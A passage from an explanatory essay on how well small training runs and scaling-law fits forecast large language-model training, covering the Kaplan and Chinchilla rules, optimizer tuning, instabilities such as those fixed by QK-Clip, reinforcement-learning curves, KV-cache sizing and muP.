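That ratio, α/β, was 0.80 in the last section's example, where the gain grew 16-fold over six orders of magnitude. If a team measures the gain correctly on its small runs but gets the ratio wrong by 5% in either direction, its forecasts vary as follows.

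| Distance beyond the small runs | True growth of the gain | Forecast with a 5% error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 2.5 | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| 10,000-fold | 6.3 | 4.4 to 9.1 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 16 | 9 to 28 |

Errors of this size are hard to see in a forecast of loss. If a team knew the made-up curve's floor and its loss at 10^20 FLOP exactly, but overestimated the slope by 5%, its forecast for 10^26 FLOP would be off by only 0.012, or 0.7% of the loss. Most people would call that a success, but the same error is equivalent to a factor of two in compute. Because loss changes so slowly with compute, a forecast can look excellent and still be too imprecise to tell a good change from a useless one.

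An error of 5% or more is plausible. Gundlach and colleagues obtained a slope of 0.093 for their Transformers. They note that another group, using the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) on slightly different data, found slopes from 0.092 to 0.106, and that a third found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. A team that tests both methods on the same text avoids much of this variation, because whatever shifts one slope tends to shift the other in the same direction. The comparison can still suffer from errors that affect only one method, most commonly from tuning.

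A developer who is only choosing between two methods doesn't need to know the exact gain. If a method already doubles efficiency in small runs and its advantage is growing, every forecast in the table leads to the same decision. The choice is harder when the curves are close together or the gain is shrinking.

Lourie and colleagues found such a case when they studied normalisation layers, which can go before each block of calculation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They tried 1,535 configurations, fitted curves to models of 4 and 34 million parameters, and checked the curves at 134 million. Pre-norm was better over this whole range. For larger models, the curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each design was assumed to have its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if the two were assumed to share one.

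Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm, which the field uses today. They argued that a fitted curve is most trustworthy near the data, and that post-norm was harder to tune at every size. Their reasoning is sensible, but the curves alone did not settle the choice, and the team knew the accepted answer before it started. The experiment used only as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, and it is a fair example of combining small experiments with judgment.

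Even correct forecasts for separate changes may not predict their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured the individual gains from the changes that lead from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, and the product of those gains was 21.7. When they made all the changes at once, the gain was 7.9. A developer who tests ten ideas separately and multiplies the results will overestimate the combined gain.

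### The wrong rule of 2020

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the scaling laws that made curve-fitting popular. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N lowered the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. The effect was small but regular over many orders of magnitude.

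The team also wrongly concluded that the best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^0.73. With 1,000 times more compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 155 times as large but train it on only 6.5 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise on a larger scale, training more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50, so 1,000 times more compute calls for a model about 32 times larger and 32 times as much text. In practice this meant around 20 tokens per parameter. For a validation run, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about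 as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher and performed better.

Hoffmann's team suspected that the two studies disagreed because of how Kaplan's team had lowered the learning rate during training. Two papers published in June 2024 found other causes.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy between the two studies to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. This hardly matters in a large model like GPT-3, where the table accounts for less than 1% of the parameters. But a model with four layers, a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6.4 million parameters in the table and only 0.8 million elsewhere. Leaving out the table makes small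 models look far smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to rise faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study at Kaplan's small scale and with Kaplan's way of counting, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 rule on two datasets and then corrected three errors behind it. Kaplan's team had ignored the arithmetic in the model's last layer, which is a large part of the total for a small model. It had also given every run the same length of warmup (the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero), which took up too much of the short runs. Finally, it had not adjusted the optimizer's settings for model size. With all three corrected, the results agreed closely with Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's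 team had suspected the learning-rate schedule, but it turned out not to be essential to explaining the difference.

So the larger study found the right rule but explained it wrongly, and it took smaller experiments to find the correct explanation. This counts against the view, mentioned in the previous section, that finding the error required a series of very expensive runs. All the errors distorted results at the small end of the range, where anyone with a modest budget could have corrected them.

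More careful small-scale work could probably have found the mistake in OpenAI's 2020 rule for model size before 2022. For a budget a hundred times larger than that of OpenAI's original runs, the 2020 rule calls for a model 29 times larger, while Chinchilla's 2022 rule calls for one 10 times larger. If p and q, the exponents on model size and data in the loss formula, are both 0.3, a model about three times too large needs roughly 40% more compute to reach the same loss. A few well-tuned runs with models of different sizes would have revealed a gap like that, at a budget far below Chinchilla's.

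Still, someone would have needed a reason to look for the error. The 2020 loss curves fit very well, and Gundlach and colleagues observe that the two rules are about equally efficient within the range Kaplan's team tested. Leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count presumably seemed harmless. The researchers in 2024 knew that there was an error and roughly how big it was, which made it much easier to find. Large runs were one way to discover that the rule failed, but routinely testing each fit on a moderately larger run might also have revealed it.

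### Optimizers and the under-tuned baseline

Researchers have recently studied the choice of optimizer with unusual care. AdamW, the standard optimizer, computes a separate adjustment for each parameter. Newer optimizers such as Muon treat a whole matrix of parameters as a unit, which takes more arithmetic per step but should require fewer steps. Papers proposing alternatives to AdamW have commonly claimed training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

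In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on one to eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. For every optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold.

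Much of the claimed progress over AdamW disappeared when Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW well. Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made a model of 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast, so an optimizer no better than AdamW could have appeared to double the speed of training because only the new optimizer had been tuned. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast. Small tuning errors could also reverse the order of the leading optimizers. For example, doubling the learning rate of one of them, SOAP, eliminated its lead over another.

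The remaining gain shrank with model size, from up to 1.4 for the smallest model to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would become slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of text. This evidence gave developers of large models no reason to switch from AdamW to Muon.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They tuned Muon and two similar optimizers thoroughly on a model of 190 million parameters and used theoretical rules to adjust the settings for larger models. The speed-up stayed near 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters, but it vanished quickly when they left the settings unchanged as the models grew. They note that with a slope as shallow as 0.05, a 2%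 change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in estimated compute, so even slightly poor settings can cancel a real gain.

The disagreement may be largely due to weight decay, a setting that steadily pulls parameters towards zero during training. Wen and colleagues had concluded that for Muon only the learning rate needed to change with model size. Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay has to change too, and that the usual way of handling it suits AdamW but can work badly for Muon. When they scaled Muon by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, much as in the earlier study. Wen and colleagues had run a full search at 1.2 billion parameters to check their extrapolated settings, but only for AdamW. Muon's small speed-up at larger scale in their study may therefore have come from a tuning error that grew with model size, rather than from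 the optimizer itself.

Some of the same researchers then tried to address the cause. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a method they call Hyperball, which holds each parameter matrix at a constant overall size. Hyperball gave the following results for models of similar size.

| Optimizer and treatment | Model size | Speed-up over AdamW |
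|---|---|---|
| Muon, only the learning rate adjusted for size | 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |
| Muon, scaled by a rule that suits AdamW | 1.4 billion | below 1.1 |
| Muon, learning rate and weight decay scaled by rules made for it | 1.4 billion | about 1.4 |
| Muon with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 |

The team also trained a model of 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, close to the point where the earlier fit had predicted that ordinary Muon would fall behind AdamW. Muon with Hyperball finished 0.04 ahead in loss, which on the made-up curve corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute. The team chose the settings for both runs by hand, so some of that lead may again come from tuning. The forecast was about ordinary Muon, so this run does not refute it. But a developer who had abandoned Muon because of the forecast would have missed an improvement that could be found with small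 experiments.

Better tuning can also reveal a gain that grows with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a reported benefit from scaling Muon's weight decay during training. In the smallest models, about 90% of the benefit disappeared once the version without scaling was tuned equally carefully. The remainder was consistent, and it grew from about 10% to 21% of the original gap as the number of active parameters rose eightfold. Tests on the smallest models alone would have led researchers to dismiss the idea as a tuning artefact.

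When a method's gain in compute is constant, its advantage in loss still shrinks with scale, because less of the loss remains above the floor. On the made-up curve, a constant gain of 1.4 lowers the loss by 0.049 at 10^20 FLOP and by only 0.012 at 10^24. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that Muon's advantage in pretraining loss shrinks as models get larger, but that alone does not support the pessimists. Researchers have to convert the advantage into compute to find out whether the gain is fading.

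The winner may even depend on whether the two optimizers get equal data or equal training time. In the small-scale tests of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 comparisons in which both optimizers saw the same data. With equal training time, AdamW was ahead for language models, because Muon's extra arithmetic took over half of its training time. Better software can reduce that overhead to a few per cent on larger models. Muon's performance also dropped more than AdamW's when the experimenters picked settings at random, so a team with little time for tuning might reasonably prefer AdamW.

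Large runs also differ from small ones in batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update to its parameters. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens and found Muon among the best optimizers. Semenov and colleagues, whose most thorough tests used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, ranked other optimizers above it. Developers of big models use far larger batches to keep thousands of processors busy. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon outperformed AdamW there while using batches twice as large for most of the run, whereas AdamW became unstable as its batches grew. Benchmarks on small models had shown little of this advantage, because short runs on a few processors don't need such large batches.

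## Failures that appear only in large runs

A scaling-law fit predicts the loss of a run that goes well, but not whether training will stay stable, whether changes tested separately will work together, whether a lower loss will bring better answers, or how the model will respond to later reinforcement learning. These unknowns are the best reasons to test at scale, although tests that use less compute can catch many of the failures.

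### When training becomes unstable

A transformer contains many attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. For every token, a head computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives an attention score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Two tokens with scores of 5 and 4 get weights of 73% and 27%. If the scores grow to 50 and 40, the first token gets 99.995%. The head then reads almost entirely from one token, and the training signal that could correct it almost vanishes. Scores can grow quickly because doubling both the query weights and the key weights quadruples the score. In bad cases the loss spikes, or it climbs and never recovers.

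The Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran into this problem when it scaled up Muon, the optimizer discussed in the previous section. In its earlier 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, the highest score rose to about 120 and then fell on its own. But *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its trillion-parameter model, describes a test run with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, in which the highest score passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. Su (2025), in *QK Clip*, reports that the team then tried lowering the learning rate for queries and keys and raising their weight decay, but neither helped. The usual remedy, normalising queries and keys before multiplying them, did not fit K2's memory-saving form of attention, because the model never assembles its full keys during inference.

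The fix that worked, QK-Clip, limits the scores directly. After each update, the training program checks the highest score in every head. If it exceeds 100, the program shrinks that head's query and key weights just enough to bring the score back down to 100. For a score of 400, it halves both. Only a few heads needed this. Kimi K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Some heads began to exceed the limit at around step 7,000 of about 220,000, and after step 70,000 all the scores stayed below it without clipping. In tests on small models, the team found no substantial loss of performance even with a limit of 30.

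This is a good case for testing beyond small models, since tests that stopped at 16 billion parameters would have made Muon look safe. It is a weaker case for testing at full scale, because the 53-billion-parameter test used a little over a quarter of K2's computation per token and its 15,000 steps were 7% of K2's total. If the batches were equally large, the test used about 2% of K2's compute. However, Su recalls encountering the problem while scaling up to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the team may have found it in a larger run and reproduced it at 53 billion. Later developers can also adopt the fix. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model trained with QK-Clip, with its scores checked every ten steps.

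Researchers can find the same weakness in much smaller runs if they deliberately provoke it. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a failure that others had seen in a 22-billion-parameter image model. They trained small language models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and found that these models fail at high learning rates in the same way that large models fail at ordinary ones. Without normalised queries and keys, the learning rate at which training diverges falls as models grow. A researcher can therefore track this limit across small models and estimate the size at which it will fall to the learning rate planned for the large run. Wortsman and colleagues extrapolated the growth of attention scores to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, then trained the model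 and confirmed the prediction.

The study also reproduced a second known failure, in which the scores for the model's output tokens drift far below zero, in a model of only 2.4 million parameters. The researchers then looked for problems that nobody had documented well, and found one in the AdamW optimizer. Gradients, the signals that tell the optimizer how to change each parameter, shrink as models grow. A small constant in AdamW's formula eventually becomes too large relative to them, which makes the updates too small. Small runs exposed this problem before it was familiar at large scale. However, the study covered slow divergence, not sudden loss spikes.

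More recent work has partly filled that gap. *MSign* (2026) reproduced sudden spikes and collapse in models with 5 million, 40 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and prevented them with a modified optimizer. The smallest model trained smoothly for about 30,000 steps before it failed, while the 1-billion-parameter model failed after about 2,000, so a short run of the small model would have missed the problem. *Musec* (2026) tested Muon at very high learning rates in three small models, and Muon failed to converge in all of them. Muon with QK-Clip failed in two and did poorly in the third. A similar test might have given Moonshot an earlier warning, although *Musec* does not establish that attention scores caused every failure.

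Remedies can also fail, depending on the rest of the training recipe. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a design based on a 7-billion-parameter model in which attention scores kept growing under the Muon optimiser even though the team had normalised queries and keys. The team had normalised all the heads in a layer together, which let a few dominate, and normalising each head separately fixed the problem. Wortsman and colleagues had already found that separate normalisation worked better in small models, though with AdamW.

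A formula can predict some growth. Normalisation layers keep a model's activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer, at a typical size of about 1, but a single activation can still reach the square root of the layer's width. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of models unrelated to Kimi K2, gives a limit of about 90 for a width of 8,192. Normalising in groups of 1,024 would lower the limit to 32, and the team found that grouping made training considerably more stable at many sizes.

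To anticipate the failures they understand, researchers mainly need to record more than the loss. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tracked six warning signs, including the size of attention scores, in models with 8 to 20 layers. None of these signs grew with depth when the team reused its settings from small models. A developer who measures such quantities at each model size in a scaling ladder can extrapolate them just as they would the loss, and may anticipate a problem while the loss still looks healthy.

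### Gains that fail to multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 7.9 times from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, whereas multiplying the separately measured gains implied 21.7. The whole shortfall came from four refinements made after 2017. Measured separately, a better activation function improved results by a factor of 1.17, a better position encoding by 1.44 and better normalisation by about 2, while the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. These gains multiply to 3.55, but the four refinements together gave only 1.33. The step from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both totals.

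Gundlach and colleagues measured each refinement by removing it from a finished modern model. This may have hurt performance more than the refinement would improve it on its own. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which may then run worse than a Model T did because its other parts no longer suit the engine.

Part of the shortfall may come from how the gains were measured. The separate gains came from individual training runs, while the combined gain of 1.33 came from curves fitted to many runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that individual runs would have put the combined gain at 2.7. When individual runs are used for both, the prediction was too high by a factor of 1.3, rather than the factor of 2.7 implied by the headline figures. An error of 30% is still as large as many of the gains that developers hope to find.

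A developer can discover this kind of shortfall without a large run. The separate measurements used a model with 3.6 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, or about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, which is one two-billionth of the compute used in the final run of Reflection's Beam. At that size, it is practical to test the changes together as well as separately. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, but eleven runs are enough to test all ten together and then leave out each in turn.

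Interactions that change with scale are harder to catch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports one from training models on maths problems. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the share of problems that an 8-billion-parameter model could eventually solve from 0.52 to 0.61. With the team's other improvements in place, removing the precise arithmetic made little difference to that model, so a leave-one-out test would have marked it as dispensable. The team kept it anyway because a component that seems redundant in one setting may protect training in another. This judgment proved sound, as removing the precise arithmetic did hurt a larger model.

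Moonshot's trouble with Muon was also partly an interaction, since Moonshot could have used the standard remedy with a different form of attention. Small runs that test changes together should catch most bad combinations, but catching one that appears only as models grow requires at least one larger run.

### From loss to task scores

Users care whether a model answers correctly, and correctness can change abruptly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a problem right to solve it. At 80% reliability per step it solves about 1% of such problems, at 90% it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. A researcher who records only final answers sees almost no correct ones from small models and then a sudden jump in larger ones.

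Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, collected existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. Earlier work had suggested that, after a suitable mathematical transformation, scores on a task follow a straight line. In the collected data, scores did so closely in only 39% of cases. Some of the remaining cases may still be predictable, for example if the scores follow a smooth curve. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could also alter the trend completely. This is a more serious problem for forecasting, because a forecast made with one setup may be useless for another.

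The 2026 study of small models by Lourie and colleagues reviews the common argument that such jumps result from the choice of metric, and concludes that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. In the example above, the share of correct steps improves steadily, so a researcher who measured it could have forecast the jump in final answers. But performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then better, and a finer measure of the same task does not necessarily remove that pattern. OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's programming results shows that task forecasts can work, but it covered one kind of task.

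A developer choosing between two designs may not need to predict how either will perform on specific tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. When they compared two normalisation layers on tasks easy enough for small models, both designs followed the same trend between loss and task performance. If this relationship holds, the design that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the associated capabilities with less compute.

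New training data breaks the correspondence between loss and task performance. A model trained on more mathematics may have a higher loss on web text and still be better at mathematics, so neither loss nor a task forecast is a reliable guide. This gap is serious because Patel and Han attributed so much of the recent progress to data. Their small runs were enough to evaluate some data, but developers use bigger models for other decisions. To decide whether to repeat factual text or rephrase it, Moonshot continued training an early version of K2. The model scored 23.8% on a test of factual recall after training on the original text ten times, and 28.9% after training on ten rephrased versions once each. A much smaller model would probably have answered too few questions correctly to show the difference, but the comparison did not require a finished K2.

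### Reinforcement learning

Forecasting is least developed for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems. They measured the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems held out of training, and fitted an S-shaped curve known as a sigmoid:

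R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is compute in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The choice of curve strongly affected the forecast. Khatri and colleagues tried to predict the ceiling of their longest run from its first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the earliest stretch. A power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. When they left out more of the early data, the same formula gave 0.74. A sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

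The successful forecasts can shorten a large run but don't yet replace it, because they all extrapolated by small factors of compute. The team predicted the pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours from the first 50,000, and at 16,000 from the first 8,000. For Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, it predicted the result at 45,000 from the first 16,000, a factor of 2.8. Marin's pretraining forecast, by contrast, covered a factor of 300. The sigmoid also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so it predicts how a run will continue but not what a larger model would do. The fitted ceiling was 0.61 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.71 for Scout, and nobody could have worked out the second number from the first.

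Large runs can also correct a misleading early comparison. Khatri and colleagues found that several methods that did well with little compute levelled off at a lower pass rate than methods that improved more slowly. Batch size, here the number of attempts per update, is a clear example. The table uses their fitted curves for two batch sizes and assumes a starting pass rate of 0.3.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, batch size 768 | Pass rate, batch size 2,048 |
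|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The larger batch overtakes the smaller one at about 38,000 GPU-hours. The crossover depends on the starting pass rate, but it stays between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours for any starting rate up to 0.45. Most of the team's first comparisons lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. At that point the larger batch looks much worse and has made only 15% of its eventual gain, which is too little to show where its ceiling lies. Letting the model write longer answers also slowed progress at first and raised the ceiling. A developer who ranked methods by their early results, or fitted curves too early, would have rejected both changes.

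Instability is a further problem, because a sigmoid fitted to a stable run cannot predict a collapse. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. One warning sign was the share of answers cut off by the length limit, since training usually broke down once it reached 10–15%. Another method, GSPO, sometimes diverged mid-run. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the team could resume from an earlier checkpoint. With Scout this failed repeatedly, and the team found no bug that would explain it. Scout produced fewer unfinished answers than the smaller model, however, so larger models are not less stable in every respect.

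*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about how far forecasts extend. Its curves fitted the observed results very closely, and extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores. They varied more for coding and planning, where training was noisier. The paper also notes that most reinforcement learning runs stop long before the sigmoid's plateau, so several teams use a simpler law in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. That law may be adequate for predicting the next doubling, but it has no ceiling, so developers cannot use it to predict that the leading method will level off first.

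### Which failures still require a full-scale run

Careful preparation on small models does not prevent every problem in a large run. The *K2-Horizon* team used a rule found in small runs to choose the learning rate for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. It also tested the batch size on three narrow models with 61 layers. Halving the batch lowered the training loss in all three but the loss on unseen text in only two, and the team halved it for the large model on that evidence. The large run still had loss spikes, and the team had to return to earlier saved versions of the model.

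DeepSeek had more persistent spikes when training its trillion-parameter models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), going back to an earlier version helped only temporarily. The team traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers and suspected that the mechanism for assigning tokens to experts made them worse. It found two remedies by experiment. One computes the assignments in advance, which adds about 20% to training time while it is active, so the team used it only when needed. The other caps the extreme values. The small-scale studies of attention scores do not cover this mechanism, so they would not have revealed the problem. Not all large sparse models are this unstable. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single isolated spike in a whole run, in which its developers monitored individual experts closely and corrected problems as they arose.

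The known failures sort roughly as follows.

| Source of failure | Now predictable from small runs | Detectable at intermediate scale | Still found only at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | Growing attention scores, if the team records them and tries high learning rates | Growth that starts only above a certain size, as with Muon | Recurring spikes from extreme values in expert layers |
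| Interaction | Most shortfalls, if the team trains the combination | Components that matter only in larger models | No clear public case |
| Task scores | Which of two designs is better on the same data | Effects of new data on hard tasks | Abrupt changes on particular tasks |
| Reinforcement learning | Little beyond warning signs such as unfinished answers | The ceiling of a stable method, from a third to a half of the run | Late divergence in the largest models, and ceilings that shorter runs never approach |

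The failures in the last column are a weaker argument for large validation runs than they seem. A test at a tenth of the final size would miss them, and a full-size test would take as much compute as training the final model. Developers therefore deal with them during the final run. The *K2-Horizon* team, for instance, saved its models about every 250 steps so that it could go back without losing much training. Validation runs are most useful for the failures in the third column, and the size they need varies widely. About 2% of the final compute was enough to expose the problem with Muon, while forecasting a reinforcement learning run still takes a third to a half of that run.

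## What theory can settle without a large run

Theory can replace a large run only if it predicts the result beforehand. Explaining a known result is easier, because theorists can adjust an explanation until it fits. So the test for a theory of training is whether it predicted something that others later confirmed at scale. Calculations of memory use pass this test easily, and rules for choosing training settings pass it in part. Theories of why scaling curves have their particular slopes haven't passed it yet.

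### What sharing keys and values saves

When a model writes text, each attention head compares the new token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens. It then blends those tokens' values, the lists of numbers that carry what each token contributes. To avoid recomputing the keys and values, the model stores them in memory, in the KV cache. But the processor must reread the whole cache for every new token. In training, it handles all the tokens of a text at once, so it can use each read for many tokens.

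Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache:

bytes per token of text = 2 · L · s · k · w

The 2 stands for keys and values, L is the number of layers, s is the number of key-value sets in each layer, k is the length of one key or value, and w is the number of bytes per stored number. In the original Transformer, every head has its own set. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set, and in grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares one. Only s differs between these designs, so if every eight heads share a set, the cache is one-eighth the size it would be if each head had its own.

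Meta's Llama 3 models have eight sets per layer. The table compares that with the alternatives, assuming keys of length 128 and two bytes per number.

| | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 |
| Query heads per layer | 32 | 64 |
| Memory for the parameters | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Cache per token, one set for every head | 524 kB | 2,621 kB |
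| Cache per token, eight sets | 131 kB | 328 kB |
| Cache per token, one set | 16 kB | 41 kB |

For a text of 128,000 tokens, the larger model would need a cache of 336 GB if every attention head had its own set of keys and values, 42 GB if the heads shared eight sets, and 5 GB if they shared one.

The same arithmetic shows when the saving matters. The processor also has to read the model's parameters for every new token, and with eight sets, the 70-billion-parameter model's cache matches the size of its parameters only at about 427,000 tokens. Below that length, shrinking the cache further does little for speed. If the model serves 32 conversations at once, each read of the parameters serves all of them, but each conversation has its own cache, so the caches together match the size of the parameters at about 13,000 tokens per conversation.

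In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) derived how much less data a model would read if its attention heads shared keys and values, then tested the idea. For the test model, a translation model with 211 million parameters and eight heads, the formula predicted one-eighth as much reading for keys and values. The time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a factor of 12, so the formula predicted the direction and rough size of the speed-up but not the exact figure. Training time barely changed, as the analysis also implied.

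Three years later, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* how much memory a model of more than 500 billion parameters would need if every head had its own keys and values. For 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each, the cache would take up 3 terabytes, three times the size of the parameters. Multi-query attention let Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which is about 2,500 times larger than Shazeer's model, handle texts up to 32 times longer. To get this benefit, the team had to divide the work among its chips differently, because the usual method copies the shared keys and values onto every chip.

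The benefit of multi-query attention tends to grow with model size, because larger models usually have more heads sharing one set of keys and values. Anyone with the formula could have calculated that growth in 2019 without a large run.

The formula does not show whether a model with shared keys and values performs as well as one with separate ones. In Shazeer's translation test, sharing them raised the loss slightly, from 1.424 to 1.439. Other ways of shrinking the cache, such as using fewer heads or shorter keys, raised it to between 1.48 and 1.52. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) tested quality on T5 XXL, a much larger Google model.

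| Version of T5 XXL | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One set for every head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| Eight sets | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| One set | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Eight sets of keys and values gave nearly all of the speed and lost almost no quality. The team made these models by averaging the keys and values of a finished model and continuing training for 5% of the original steps, so it could check quality without a full run. It also found a problem that no memory formula would predict. When it trained smaller models with multi-query attention from scratch, the loss often spiked, and the models diverged as soon as the team fine-tuned them on long texts.

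The method extends to more complicated designs. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, which all the heads share. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache at 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, 57 times less than if each head stored its own set of numbers. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) finds that latent attention needs 3.56 times less cache than grouped-query attention but 4.25 times more arithmetic.

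Most of the extra arithmetic takes no extra time on current hardware. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The grouped design performs 16 operations for each byte it reads, which leaves the processor idle most of the time, while DeepSeek's performs about 240. DeepSeek ran large experiments on its design, but it didn't need them to establish the memory saving.

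### How settings change with width

The best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one. The maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules for adapting a small model's settings to a larger one. The rules are based on what happens when a model becomes wider, meaning each layer passes on a longer list of numbers.

Each number in a layer's output is a sum of n weighted inputs, where n is the width. Before training, the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Starting with weights of about 1/√n therefore keeps the output near 1 at any width. Each training update moves the weights in directions that suit the current inputs, so the resulting changes add up instead of cancelling, and their total grows as n. Optimizers like Adam move every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and inputs of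 about 1, one step can change an output by up to 0.26 at width 256, but by up to 4.1 at width 4,096, which is more than the output itself.

Lowering the learning rate for the whole model would stop this, but the embedding table would hardly learn at the much lower rate, because changes to it do not grow with width. muP gives each part of the model its own rate. As the model widens, it aims to hold constant the typical size of each layer's outputs and the amount by which one training step changes them. For Adam, multiplying the width by m changes the settings as follows.

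| Part of the model | Size of the initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by √m | divided by m |
| Output layer | divided by m | divided by m |

Attention scores also need a correction, because queries and keys become correlated during training. muP therefore divides their dot product by the key dimension instead of by its square root.

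Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Tensor Programs V*, 2022) tested the rules on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They made a small copy of the model with about 40 million parameters by cutting its width from 4,096 to 256. They searched for good settings on the small model and used them to train the large one. The search used 7% as much compute as the large run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size.

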